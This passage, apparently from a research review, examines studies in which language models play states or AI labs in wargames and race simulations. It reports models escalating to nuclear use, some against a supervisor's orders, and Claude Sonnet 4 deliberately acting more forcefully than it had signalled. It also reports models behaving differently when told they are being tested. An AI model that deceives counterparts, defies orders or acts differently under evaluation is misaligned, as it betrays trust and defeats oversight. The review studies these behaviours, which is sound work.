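| Dave and colleagues | Models as six laboratories, funders and a regulator | 40 monthly rounds | 15 matched runs for each of three models |
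| Intelligence Rising | People, usually in four teams | Four to five hours | 43 |
| Two Moonshots | People as US officials | Two turns | 6 |

A fair comparison would give people and models the same scenario, information and choices. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) does this for geopolitical crises, comparing six models' choices with human results in four simulations that have fixed menus of actions and run over several rounds. No one appears to have published a similar comparison for Intelligence Rising or Two Moonshots, although suitable software exists. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a program that lets people, models or a mix of the two carry out every stage of a written wargame. One of its test cases was a tabletop exercise about an AI incident.

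The referee should not know which players are people. Researchers should also define what counts as a race before the first game, for example two companies cutting their safety budgets after a rival's advance. Otherwise they will be comparing a facilitator's impression of the human games with a computer's count of the models' moves. Fictional company names would also help, because a model told that it runs Anthropic or DeepSeek may act out what it has read about that company.

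Researchers would have to check that the players understand the game before interpreting their moves, as Pham and colleagues did with the race game. Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model behaves consistently when the same task is worded differently. They found that giving a model the correct arithmetic could change its later moves, so human players should have a calculator if the models do.

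A RAND session also involves at least ten people arguing with each other, so a single model's reply is not equivalent to it. Researchers could compare individual people with individual models, or groups with groups, though a group of copies of one model may lack the disagreements that make a committee useful.

Running enough games may be the hardest requirement to meet. If a race broke out in 80% of human games and 60% of model games, researchers would need about 80 games of each kind to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Intelligence Rising's facilitators took nearly four years to run 43 games.

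### Forecasting with one prompt or many actors

Some researchers use role-played actors to predict the effects of a policy, on the theory that each actor will represent its own interests better than an outside observer could. Le and colleagues tested this with PolicyCast, a collection of 1,260 AI policies. For each of 153 policies from 2024 or later, models predicted which of 34 kinds of organisation the policy would affect and whether it would help or harm them. The researchers compared using a single prompt for all the organisations with having a separate copy of the model answer for each.

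The single prompt predicted benefit or harm better than the separate actors did with all three models tested (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B). It scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights both equally. The score changed by at most 0.02 when the separate actors could read one another's answers and revise their own. Longer conversations didn't help either in a smaller test with 20 policies. Twenty rounds of targeted messages lowered Qwen2.5-72B's score by 0.09, and debate left it unchanged because the actors rarely changed their answers.

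Le and colleagues think a single prompt works better because the model can compare all the organisations at once. The correct answers in the main test came from Claude Sonnet 4.5's reading of published expert analyses, so the scores measure agreement with those analyses more than accuracy about what happened. The three models are also old now. Still, the comparison used the same policies and models throughout, and it does not support the idea that splitting a forecast among actors makes it more accurate.

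Even a single prompt can do worse than a simple rule. When Le and colleagues tested predictions of whether 99 bills would pass, a model that read the text scored 0.80, while a rule based only on whether the bill was a US federal one scored 0.86. Adding earlier events to the prompt raised the model's score to 0.89. A role-played simulation used for forecasting should at least have to beat both a single prompt and a simple rule. Studying secrecy or bluffing still requires separate actors, because companies can't hide their plans from each other when one prompt contains them all.

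## Arms racing and escalation when models play states in a crisis

A company that falls behind in an AI race can spend more or cut corners on safety, and a state can also build up its arms, threaten its rival or attack it. Wargames in which models lead states therefore test how far a model will escalate under competitive pressure. Some run long enough for a model to build trust and then break it.

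### Eight nations and an arms build-up

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Some of the nations wanted to overturn the existing world order. Each day, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that included trade talks, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

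All five models tested showed some escalation and tended to develop arms races, which in rare cases ended in a nuclear attack. Most of the models escalated even when the game began without an incident. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models with similar results, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

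The five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old. The design is still useful because nations could build up their forces over time, which resembles an AI race more than a choice between attacking and backing down does.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied a more intense crisis in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has far more warheads, and State Beta has the larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

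A model goes through three steps each turn, and the text from each step feeds into the next:

1. **Reflect.** It assesses the situation, the rival's honesty and its own skill at forecasting.
2. **Forecast.** It predicts the rival's next action and rates its confidence.
3. **Decide.** It announces what it intends to do (the signal), then chooses an action, which may be different.

Both sides act at the same time and see each other's signals only after the turn. A signal can therefore build or damage a reputation, but it can't prevent a clash on the same turn.

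The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number, which the models did not see. A limited nuclear strike on a military target is 450, a threat to destroy major cities is 850 and full nuclear war is 1,000. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points wins the game. Any action numbered 125 or higher, where nuclear threats begin, has a 5% to 15% chance of going further than the player intended. The rival sees the result but doesn't learn that it was an accident.

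At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The table shows how often each model reached each level and how often its actions roughly matched its signals.

| Model | Limited strike or higher (share of games) | Threat to cities or higher (share of games) | Full nuclear war (share of games) | Actions matching signals |
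|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 75% |

The first column may slightly overstate nuclear use, because two of the actions above 450 are only threats. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times by accident after choosing a less extreme action. Gemini chose full nuclear war once, on the fourth turn of a game whose prompt warned that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation".

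Nuclear moves seldom made the other side back down. Rivals de-escalated after about a quarter of all nuclear-level actions, including threats, and after fewer than a fifth of those at 450 or above.

### Keeping and breaking their word

Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at the lowest levels of force, but between 200 and 500 on the scale, 70% of its actions were more forceful than it had announced. In private reasoning quoted in Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Claude predicted that its rival would count on "continued restraint" and wrote that its own "dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

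GPT-5.2's actions usually matched its signals, and in games without a deadline it did very little, so its rivals learned that they could escalate safely. It tended to overestimate their restraint. It once attributed Claude's habit of escalating further than it had signaled to "poor self-calibration", though this looked more like a tactic.

Half the time, Gemini 3 Flash did either more or less than it had signaled. Playing State Beta, it wrote, "I know when I am performing for the cameras". Payne compares this to President Nixon's "madman theory" of appearing irrational to frighten an opponent. But the prompt described Beta's leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, so Gemini may have been playing the part it was given. Payne replies that each model played both states and kept its distinctive habits. This is good evidence that the models differ, but not that Gemini would have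 adopted the madman role without the description.

A reputation could also mislead a rival when circumstances changed. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and thought GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a stated deadline, between turns 12 and 20, at which the side with more territory would win. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. Counting its game against itself, it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline, but only two of six with one.

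The scenario closest to an AI race is the Strategic Resource Race. Two states compete for the last accessible deposits of minerals that will decide "technological leadership for the next generation". The state that holds more territory after 15 turns takes everything. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 was behind and reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

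The deadlines came with more alarming stories, however, so their effect is hard to isolate. In one deadline scenario, failure to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another, the players' government faced overthrow. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges this, but also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, before the deadline was enforced. That supports the deadline explanation, though Payne gives no figures for those rounds. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a better test.

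*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested time pressure separately from other factors. GPT-4o mini rated its willingness to order a military intervention from 0 to 100 in five scenarios, while Chupilkin varied seven facts in every possible combination. A high chance of victory raised the score by about 23 points, and strong domestic support by about 26. Telling the model that the window of opportunity was "closing soon" had no reliable effect in most scenarios, although some larger models gave it more weight.

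The two results may be compatible. A leader who lets an opportunity pass can keep what the country already has, but a player who is behind on the last turn of Payne's game loses the whole contest. The prospect of certain defeat may therefore matter more than urgency.

### A game that rewards force

Payne finds it striking that no model ever chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The scoring is a simpler explanation than the models' character, because a player trying to win has almost no reason to concede. The more forceful side gains territory, so a player who concedes loses territory and gets nothing in return. The players can't sign a treaty that leaves both better off, and under the rules, mutual destruction occurs only if both choose full nuclear war on the same turn.

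No people played Payne's game, so it can't show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons under the same rules. Payne contrasts the models with the record of real leaders since 1945, but those leaders were not playing for points.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, gives a less alarming picture. It describes games run with models in which any nuclear use was usually limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining. By contrast, Payne's rules declare a winner even when neither side achieves a knockout.

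Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. When the researchers gave a model the same crisis prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. How often a model recommended nuclear threats or use depended on which country it was advising.

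The rate below 2% and the 95% of games with nuclear use measure different things. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it. At 10% per decision, 96% would. Repeated chances therefore explain part of the gap, and the scoring, the stories and the rival's escalation may explain the rest.

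### Models beside people

The most direct comparison with experts uses older models. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran the same simulated US–China crisis with 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and separately with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the scenario, an American carrier group meets a large fleet of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Players first decide how to respond and whether to use a new AI weapon. In the second move, they learn that the weapon has misfired and killed or injured Chinese militia members, and must respond to China's reaction.

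Each model had to simulate a team of people and reproduce the team's decisions, so the experiment tests prediction more than the model's own preferences. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at frequencies that did not differ significantly from the experts'. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so the newer models were no closer to the experts on this measure.

In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon for automated targeting more often. After de-escalating in the first move, expert teams took aggressive action in the second 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o.

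Members of the simulated teams also made short statements when discussing the crisis and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers asked for more disagreement. Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference, so these models were poor substitutes for a varied group of people.

In the crisis simulations by Solopova and colleagues, newer models chose the same action as groups of business students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. The second-round agreement was hardly better than chance, since each menu had three to six options and random picks would have matched the students' choices about 17% to 33% of the time.

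Part of the fall may come from the procedure, because the students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while the prompt asked each model to choose actions for both rounds in a single reply. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round. The models still justified their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation.

### Changing the design

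In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested two small changes to a version of the game by Rivera and colleagues. If escalation came from a fixed trait of the models, these changes should make little difference. Elbaum and Panter ran each version ten times with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

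The first change lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, from 1 to 0.01. This reduced the average escalation score by 48%. The second changed the instructions for the model's private reasoning. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Asking it to balance its goals against the risk of provoking rivals reduced the score by 28%, while giving it a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%.

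Elbaum and Panter's results are not enough to support their conclusion that calls to restrict models in national security work are premature. Some escalation remained at the end of the 14 days with either change, and the experiment did not measure whether the nations achieved their other goals. A model told to think about de-escalation may escalate less simply because it follows instructions, and its advice could still be poor. The results do show that the original level of escalation could be changed. The language a model reasons in may also matter, since *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

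Goals may matter even more. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which the models set their own goals and wrote their moves freely. In the first version, the models carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided both war and demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

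League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggest that the models' objective caused the escalation. They contrast this explanation with one in a War on the Rocks essay by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the large amount of writing about coercion and deterrence in the models' training data. Both explanations can be true, since an order to win may lead a model to draw on what it has read about winning.

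Each version was run only a few times, so the evidence for either is weak. League and Dawson also let players write their own moves, unlike Payne, and they say they don't know which difference mattered. They propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately. Until someone runs that experiment, Payne's 95% is best read as a result for models that play to win under rules that reward force.

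### From military crisis to AI race

These results may apply to AI development because it resembles a crisis between states in some ways, but the two differ in who the players are, how quickly they act and where the danger comes from.

| Feature | Nuclear crisis game | AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Falling behind | Lost territory can end the game | A rival's lead may decide a market or the balance of power |
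| The rival's word | A signal binds nobody | A pledge without inspection or penalties binds nobody |
| Pace | An action takes effect within a turn | Laboratories build capability over months or years |
| Players | States with armed forces | Mostly private firms, with customers, investors and regulators |
| Source of danger | Attacks, including ones that go too far | The technology can also fail without an attack |

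The first two rows are the strongest reason to take the crisis games seriously. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the last turn of the resource race would also make sense to a laboratory that expected its rival's next release to settle the contest. Claude's record of keeping small promises did not predict what it would do when more was at stake, which is a warning for any agreement to slow AI development.

The last row gives the strongest reason for caution. In a nuclear crisis, holding back protects a state only if its rival also holds back. A laboratory that spends more time on safety reduces the danger from its own system even if its rivals keep racing, so it has a reason for restraint that Payne's players lacked, although careless rivals can still harm it.

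The slower pace of AI development leaves time for inspections and negotiation, but it also lets a laboratory increase the danger through many small steps, none as obvious as a first nuclear strike. Private firms also risk less than states when they lose, since a firm that loses a market usually survives and can merge, change products or ask for regulation. This difference would shrink if governments took control of AI development. In the Intelligence Rising exercises, the losing side often turned to military action. Crisis games are more relevant to that stage than to competition between companies.

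Jensen and colleagues asked the same models about crises, arms control and building nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "no escalation" in crises more often than any other model (58%), but declined to cooperate on arms control in 69% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, yet refused arms control more often than five of the other seven models. If a model's choices in a nuclear crisis are a poor guide to its answers on nuclear arms control, they are probably an even poorer guide to its answers on limiting AI.

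In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options and suggest their own. The models did so in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Some apparent opposition to agreements may therefore arise because the only listed options were "cooperate" and "do not cooperate".

All eight models recommended against acquiring nuclear weapons in at least 99% of their answers. That restraint is no more likely to carry over to an AI race than Payne's rates of nuclear use are. There is a long-standing treaty and a strong norm against the spread of nuclear weapons, and neither exists for advanced AI.

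The findings most likely to carry over to an AI race concern what changes a model's behaviour. League and Dawson's game suggests that instructions to win can make a model more aggressive, and the simulation by Ghiberdic and Zoe L suggests the same for companies. A model can also abandon restraint when it expects to lose and has no later chance to recover. In a limited parallel outside military games, Qwen3-235B often contributed nothing in the last round of a shared-pool experiment by Huynh and colleagues.

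The race game ends at a random round, so it doesn't test the deadline effect. Researchers could test it by announcing the final round in half of the races and leaving everything else unchanged. If models that had played Safe switched to Unsafe near the announced end, especially when they were behind, that would be evidence of the effect outside simulated nuclear crises.

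## Whose choice it is: assigned personas, wording and signs of a test

When a model playing an executive chooses Unsafe, the choice may come from the model's own tendencies or from the prompt's description of the executive. A **leaning** is a tendency that a model keeps when its role and the wording of the prompt change. **Obedience** is choosing a move because the prompt calls for it, so the move changes when the instruction does. Games played with a single prompt can't separate the two, because a model told to be bold may make the same moves whether it is following the instruction or would have been bold anyway. Researchers can separate them by changing only the prompt and keeping the rules and payoffs fixed.

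Some changes to a prompt give a model a reason to act differently. A story in which a rushed release could cut off a city's power has stakes that a table of numbers leaves out, and a model that is more careful in the story may be applying the same values in both cases. A change in behaviour is stronger evidence against the model having a leaning when the change in wording should not matter, such as when two answers are listed in reverse order.

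### Personas in the race game

The race game gives the clearest evidence that models obey an assigned persona. Pham and colleagues wrote six risk personas, from a very cautious executive to a very bold one, and included one in every prompt of a race. They based the six levels on the kind of gambles that Fernández Domingos and Han had offered to people. The table shows how much each model's Unsafe rate rose from the most cautious persona to the boldest.

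| Model | Rise in Unsafe rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.3 |

For some models, the persona affected choices far more than the game's risk level did. Without a persona, raising the risk cap from 10% to 90% changed the Unsafe rates of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano by about two points and one point, respectively. A persona sentence about the executive's attitude to risk changed them by 50 and 98 points. Gemini 3 Flash responded to both. Its Unsafe rate fell by 46 points between the lowest and highest caps and rose by 63 points between the extreme personas.

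The same instruction also had very different effects on different models. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest Unsafe rate of the seven models with the most cautious persona, but its rate with the boldest persona was within 1.3 points of the highest. A ranking of the models by recklessness would therefore depend on which persona the researchers chose.

Older models did not always respond to personas this way. In the US–China crisis simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, personas made no significant difference, but the model was reporting an imagined team's decision. In the race game, the persona describes the player making the move, which makes it harder to ignore.

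By contrast, the gambles people chose before the race barely predicted their play, as Fernández Domingos and Han had already found. Among 341 people, Pham and colleagues found a correlation of −0.015 between gamble and Unsafe rate, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The average Unsafe rate was between 49% and 62% for each of the six gambles. The gamble may still be related to a person's style of play, since the choices differed between clusters of people with similar trajectories.

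The human figure comes from measuring a disposition that each participant already had, and nobody asked the participants to act on it during the race. The model figure comes from an instruction repeated throughout the race. The difference between the figures therefore doesn't show that attitudes to risk determine how models play but not how people do. If Fernández Domingos and Han had told people to play as a fearless executive and paid them for staying in character, the participants' Unsafe rates would probably have changed a great deal too.

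A comparable test for models would leave out the persona, ask each model to choose a gamble, and check whether that choice predicts how it plays. It would need many models, because a correlation across only seven would be very uncertain. Until someone runs such a test, the rise of 50.5 to 98.3 points is evidence of how strongly models follow a risk instruction, not of how much risk they would take without one.

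An instruction can have a large effect even when it is a small part of the prompt. In Elbaum and Panter's wargame, the highly effective request to think about de-escalation added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

### Roles that compete with payoffs

A persona can outweigh payoffs that the model has been shown. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had copies of one model play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a group of citizens. Each copy made a single choice, such as whether a factory should pollute or produce cleanly. All four protecting the environment was a Nash equilibrium in 41 of the 53 scenarios, and all four neglecting it was an equilibrium in the other 12.

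The researchers varied whether the prompt contained a persona and whether it contained the full payoff table. They counted how often the four choices formed an equilibrium. The table gives the results for two of their four models.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-32B, "protect" scenarios | Qwen2.5-32B, "neglect" scenarios | Llama-3.1-8B, "protect" scenarios | Llama-3.1-8B, "neglect" scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
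| Persona, no payoffs | 89% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Persona and payoffs | 75% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| No persona, no payoffs | 96% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Payoffs, no persona | 17% | 90% | 93% | 0% |

In 90% of runs without a persona, Qwen2.5-32B reached the equilibrium in which everyone neglects the environment. It never did so with a persona, even when it could read the payoffs. Llama-3.1-8B barely changed. Mistral-7B never reached the "neglect" equilibrium, but its rate in the "protect" scenarios fell from 98% to 50% when it had no persona and the payoffs became visible.

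The prompt for the industrialist persona described someone who prefers "profitability and flexibility" but worries that scandals could bring harsh regulation. In one "neglect" scenario, Qwen2.5-7B still chose clean production for the industrialist, citing long-term sustainability and corporate responsibility. The choice seems to have come partly from the prompt and partly from the model's own idea of a responsible business leader.

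The 90-point shift is weaker evidence about the model's own choice than it appears, because the prompt without a persona also gave instructions. It told each copy that it was "a player in a strategic game" and should choose on the basis of the payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad were therefore comparing an instruction to play a role with an instruction to play for points. Qwen2.5-32B did not follow the second instruction well. In the "protect" scenarios, when given the payoffs and no persona, it reached an equilibrium in only 17% of runs, although a player guided by the payoffs should have done so far more often. The phrase "strategic game" may have prompted selfish play regardless of the payoffs.

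The measure also exaggerates how much the players followed their personas instead of the payoffs, because an equilibrium requires all four to choose correctly. If each player independently followed the payoffs half the time, all four would do so in only about 6% of runs. The models are small and old by current standards, so the effect may be a different size in newer ones.

The wording of a persona also affected the outcome. The researchers tried seven versions, including a bare job title, a crude stereotype and an instruction to base decisions on the payoffs and use the persona only for style. Across the seven, the same scenario produced more than two different outcomes on average and as many as five. If a simulation uses only one description of "the industrialist", its results may therefore be an effect of that description.

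### The name of a country

A country's name can work as a persona even if the prompt adds no description. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) started with 400 expert-written foreign policy scenarios about "Actor A" and "Actor B". They replaced these labels with real countries, which produced 66,473 questions for seven models from 2024. All seven showed some bias by country, and they often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom.

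We can't tell the cause of this bias from its direction. A model may have learned from its training data that the United States uses force abroad more often, or it may tend to avoid helping Russia or China attack anyone. The choice of opponent could also contribute. In one scenario about disputed territory, the country pairs include the United States against Mexico and Russia against China. A model might advise Russia to hold back because China could retaliate strongly, in which case it would be responding to the balance of power rather than to Russia's name.

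The result matters for simulations of a race between American and Chinese laboratories. If copies of one model play both sides, a difference between the sides may come from the country names in the prompts. Researchers could check by rerunning each race with the country names swapped but not the resources.

### One game in different words

Assigning a persona is a request for a kind of behaviour, so a change in behaviour is expected. Changing the story or labels without changing the game is a harder test. Pham and colleagues presented the race game through eight different stories and replaced the labels Safe and Unsafe with P and Q. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, at temperature zero.

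The model played 768 full races. It never chose Unsafe in the technology story at any risk cap, but its Unsafe rate reached about a third in other stories. The largest gap between a story and an abstract version of the game was 34 percentage points. The researchers also gave the model saved positions from the middle of races and asked for a single new move, which didn't affect later rounds. The largest gap in that test was 16.7 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest how a small effect of wording can grow. In a full race, one changed move alters the history in the next prompt, which may alter the next move too.

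The results also depended on which letter stood for Safe. Six of the stories led to different play from the abstract version when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe. Since the model never played Unsafe in the technology story, its Unsafe moves in the other stories seem to have come entirely from races in which Q meant Unsafe. A slight preference for answering "Q" would explain that pattern even if the model had no attitude to safety.

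Pham and colleagues treat this result as confounded. They switched the meaning of the letters between odd and even repetitions of the experiment, when they should have tried both meanings under the same random conditions, so a difference between the letters may partly be a difference between the repetitions. The model had also failed the comprehension test, updating the state of the race correctly only 12.5% of the time and scoring the end of a race correctly 17.2% of the time. A model that has lost track of the race may rely on superficial cues. The result is a good reason to test labels before interpreting a race, but it can't show that a model which understands the game would be swayed in the same way.

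Cobben and colleagues ran wording tests on many more models. When they added the payoff numbers to the stories in GT-HarmBench, the share of Prisoner's Dilemmas and Chicken games that ended in the best joint outcome fell by about 11 percentage points on average. It fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. The numbers made the stories look more like exercises in game theory without adding any new consequences.

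Removing the stories had a much larger effect. Given only a payoff table and the labels "Action A" and "Action B", 12 of the 14 models tested reached mutual cooperation in almost none of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of mutual cooperation fell from 98% to about zero. The large gaps between models seen with the stories nearly disappeared, with GPT-4o the main exception at about 29%.

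Still, Opus 4.5's cooperation seems to depend on the harm that the stories describe, not on incidental wording. Without a story, its success rate in Stag Hunts rose from 70% to 90%. So with bare numbers it played much as a selfish player who trusts its partner would, while in the stories it gave up its own advantage to avoid an arms race or a dangerous release. That difference is sensible, because nobody could be hurt in the games with only numbers.

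The order of the options, by contrast, carries no information about harm. Two copies of a model can succeed in a Coordination game by both picking whichever option comes first. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order, the success rate fell by 10.5 points on average, so some of the apparent coordination came from a shared habit of choosing the first option. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points, while GPT-4o lost 18 and Qwen3 30B lost 21.

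### Telling a model that it is being tested

A prompt can also influence a model by revealing why someone is asking. **Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If models behave better when they recognise a test, they will look more careful in tests than they are in real use.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) measured how models' answers change when the prompt says they are being tested. Twenty recent models played a national leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy, and rated their willingness from 0 to 100. The prompt described five factors as either low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties, and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then did so again with one sentence added at the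 start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

That sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's score fell. The smallest drop was 5 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the largest was 27, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which went from 26.8 to about zero.

The sentence also changed which fact had the largest effect on the models' answers. It was the chance of success for 17 models without the sentence, and civilian casualties for 12 models with it. Models gave a narrower range of scores with the sentence, so Chupilkin adjusted for this to compare the two conditions. On the adjusted scale, the effect of a high chance of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79 and that of domestic support from 0.60 to 0.30. The effects of military losses and economic cost also fell, while that of civilian casualties rose from 0.81 to 0.88, which could be chance. So the models mostly gave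 less weight to the reasons for war, and it is not clear that they gave more weight to civilian casualties.

Chupilkin does not call this deception, and the design could not show that it was. The sentence mentions both a test and its subject, human values. A model that treated "human values" as a hint about the desired answer would give lower scores by following the hint, much as it would follow a persona. The original prompt, with its list of facts and request for a score, already looks like a test, so some models may have recognized it as one even without the sentence. Prompts that mentioned a test of strategic skill, or human values without a test, would help to separate these explanations.

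Cobben and colleagues looked for models that noticed they were being tested without being told. They had Claude Sonnet 5 read 2,666 reasoning traces from ten models and flag any in which the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour to pass it. It flagged nine (0.34%), seven of them from Prisoner's Dilemmas. No model had more than about 1% of its traces flagged.

The two findings can both be true, because the studies measured different things. Chupilkin measured how models respond when the prompt tells them about a test, and Cobben and colleagues measured how often models write that they have noticed one. Models could rarely mention a test and still behave very differently whenever they were sure they were in one.

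The 0.34% also includes only recognition that appears in writing. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and for five of the ten models the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit such remarks. Awareness could not have noticeably affected GT-HarmBench's results if the nine flagged traces were the only cases, but the effect could be large if silent recognition is common.

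Researchers could learn more by combining the two methods. They could give one group of models the GT-HarmBench stories unchanged, add Chupilkin's sentence announcing a test for a second group, and tell a third that a real organisation will act on the answer. If models made the same choices in the unchanged stories as in the announced test, but different ones when told that the decision was real, that would suggest that they had been treating the unchanged stories as a test. The same three versions would work for the race game.

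### Differences that survive a change of prompt

Even a prompt without a persona has a story, a set of labels and a scoring rule that can influence the model's choice, so an Unsafe rate always depends on both the model and the prompt. Comparing models on the same prompts cancels out any effect the prompts have on every model alike. A difference between models that persists across many personas and wordings is the best evidence that the models have different tendencies.

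The personas in Pham and colleagues' larger races allow a rough check for two models. The table combines all positions in races with three to five players.

| Persona | GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rate | GPT-5.4-nano's Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 84% |
| Two most cautious | 7% | 3% |
| Two in the middle | 38% | 95% |
| Two boldest | 58% | 99% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe far more often with no persona, a moderate one or a bold one. With a cautious persona, the gap reversed slightly. This is some evidence that GPT-5.4-nano leans towards Unsafe play, but a plain instruction to be careful is enough to remove that leaning. The evidence would be stronger if the gap also remained after a change of story and labels, which this comparison did not test.

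In other studies, differences between models persisted through some changes of role or subject. In Payne's nuclear crises, each model kept its distinctive habits when it played either state. In the foreign policy scenarios by Jensen and colleagues, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o across a large set of country pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast stayed at opposite extremes over 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas about subjects as different as drug trials and autonomous weapons. That last difference disappeared without the stories, so it is better described as a difference in how the two models treat harm to people than in how they play a Prisoner's Dilemma.

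In the environmental games, Llama-3.1-8B made much the same choices with and without a persona. This could mean either that it leans towards protecting the environment or that it can't use a payoff table. To tell these apart, researchers need to include versions of the game in which any competent player who wanted to protect the environment would change its move.

A proper test would run every model on every combination of persona, story, label and statement about testing, then measure how much of the variation in moves comes from the model, from the prompt, and from particular pairings of the two. The race game's persona results can't yet be divided up this way, because the persona and wording experiments were separate and covered different models.

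Such a test might also find that the most stable difference between models is how much the prompt changes their choices. The most extreme personas shifted GPT-5.4-nano's choices almost twice as far as GPT-5-nano's. If that gap held for other kinds of instruction, it would be a real difference between the two models, but it would also mean that whoever writes the prompt has more influence over GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

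## What the models say they are doing, and whether it explains their moves

Changing a prompt and comparing the results can show what a model's choice depends on, but it takes many runs. Reading a reasoning trace is quicker, and the trace often gives a clear account of why the model raced or held back. That account explains the move only if the model understood the game and the reasons it wrote down led to its choice.

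### Eight kinds of argument

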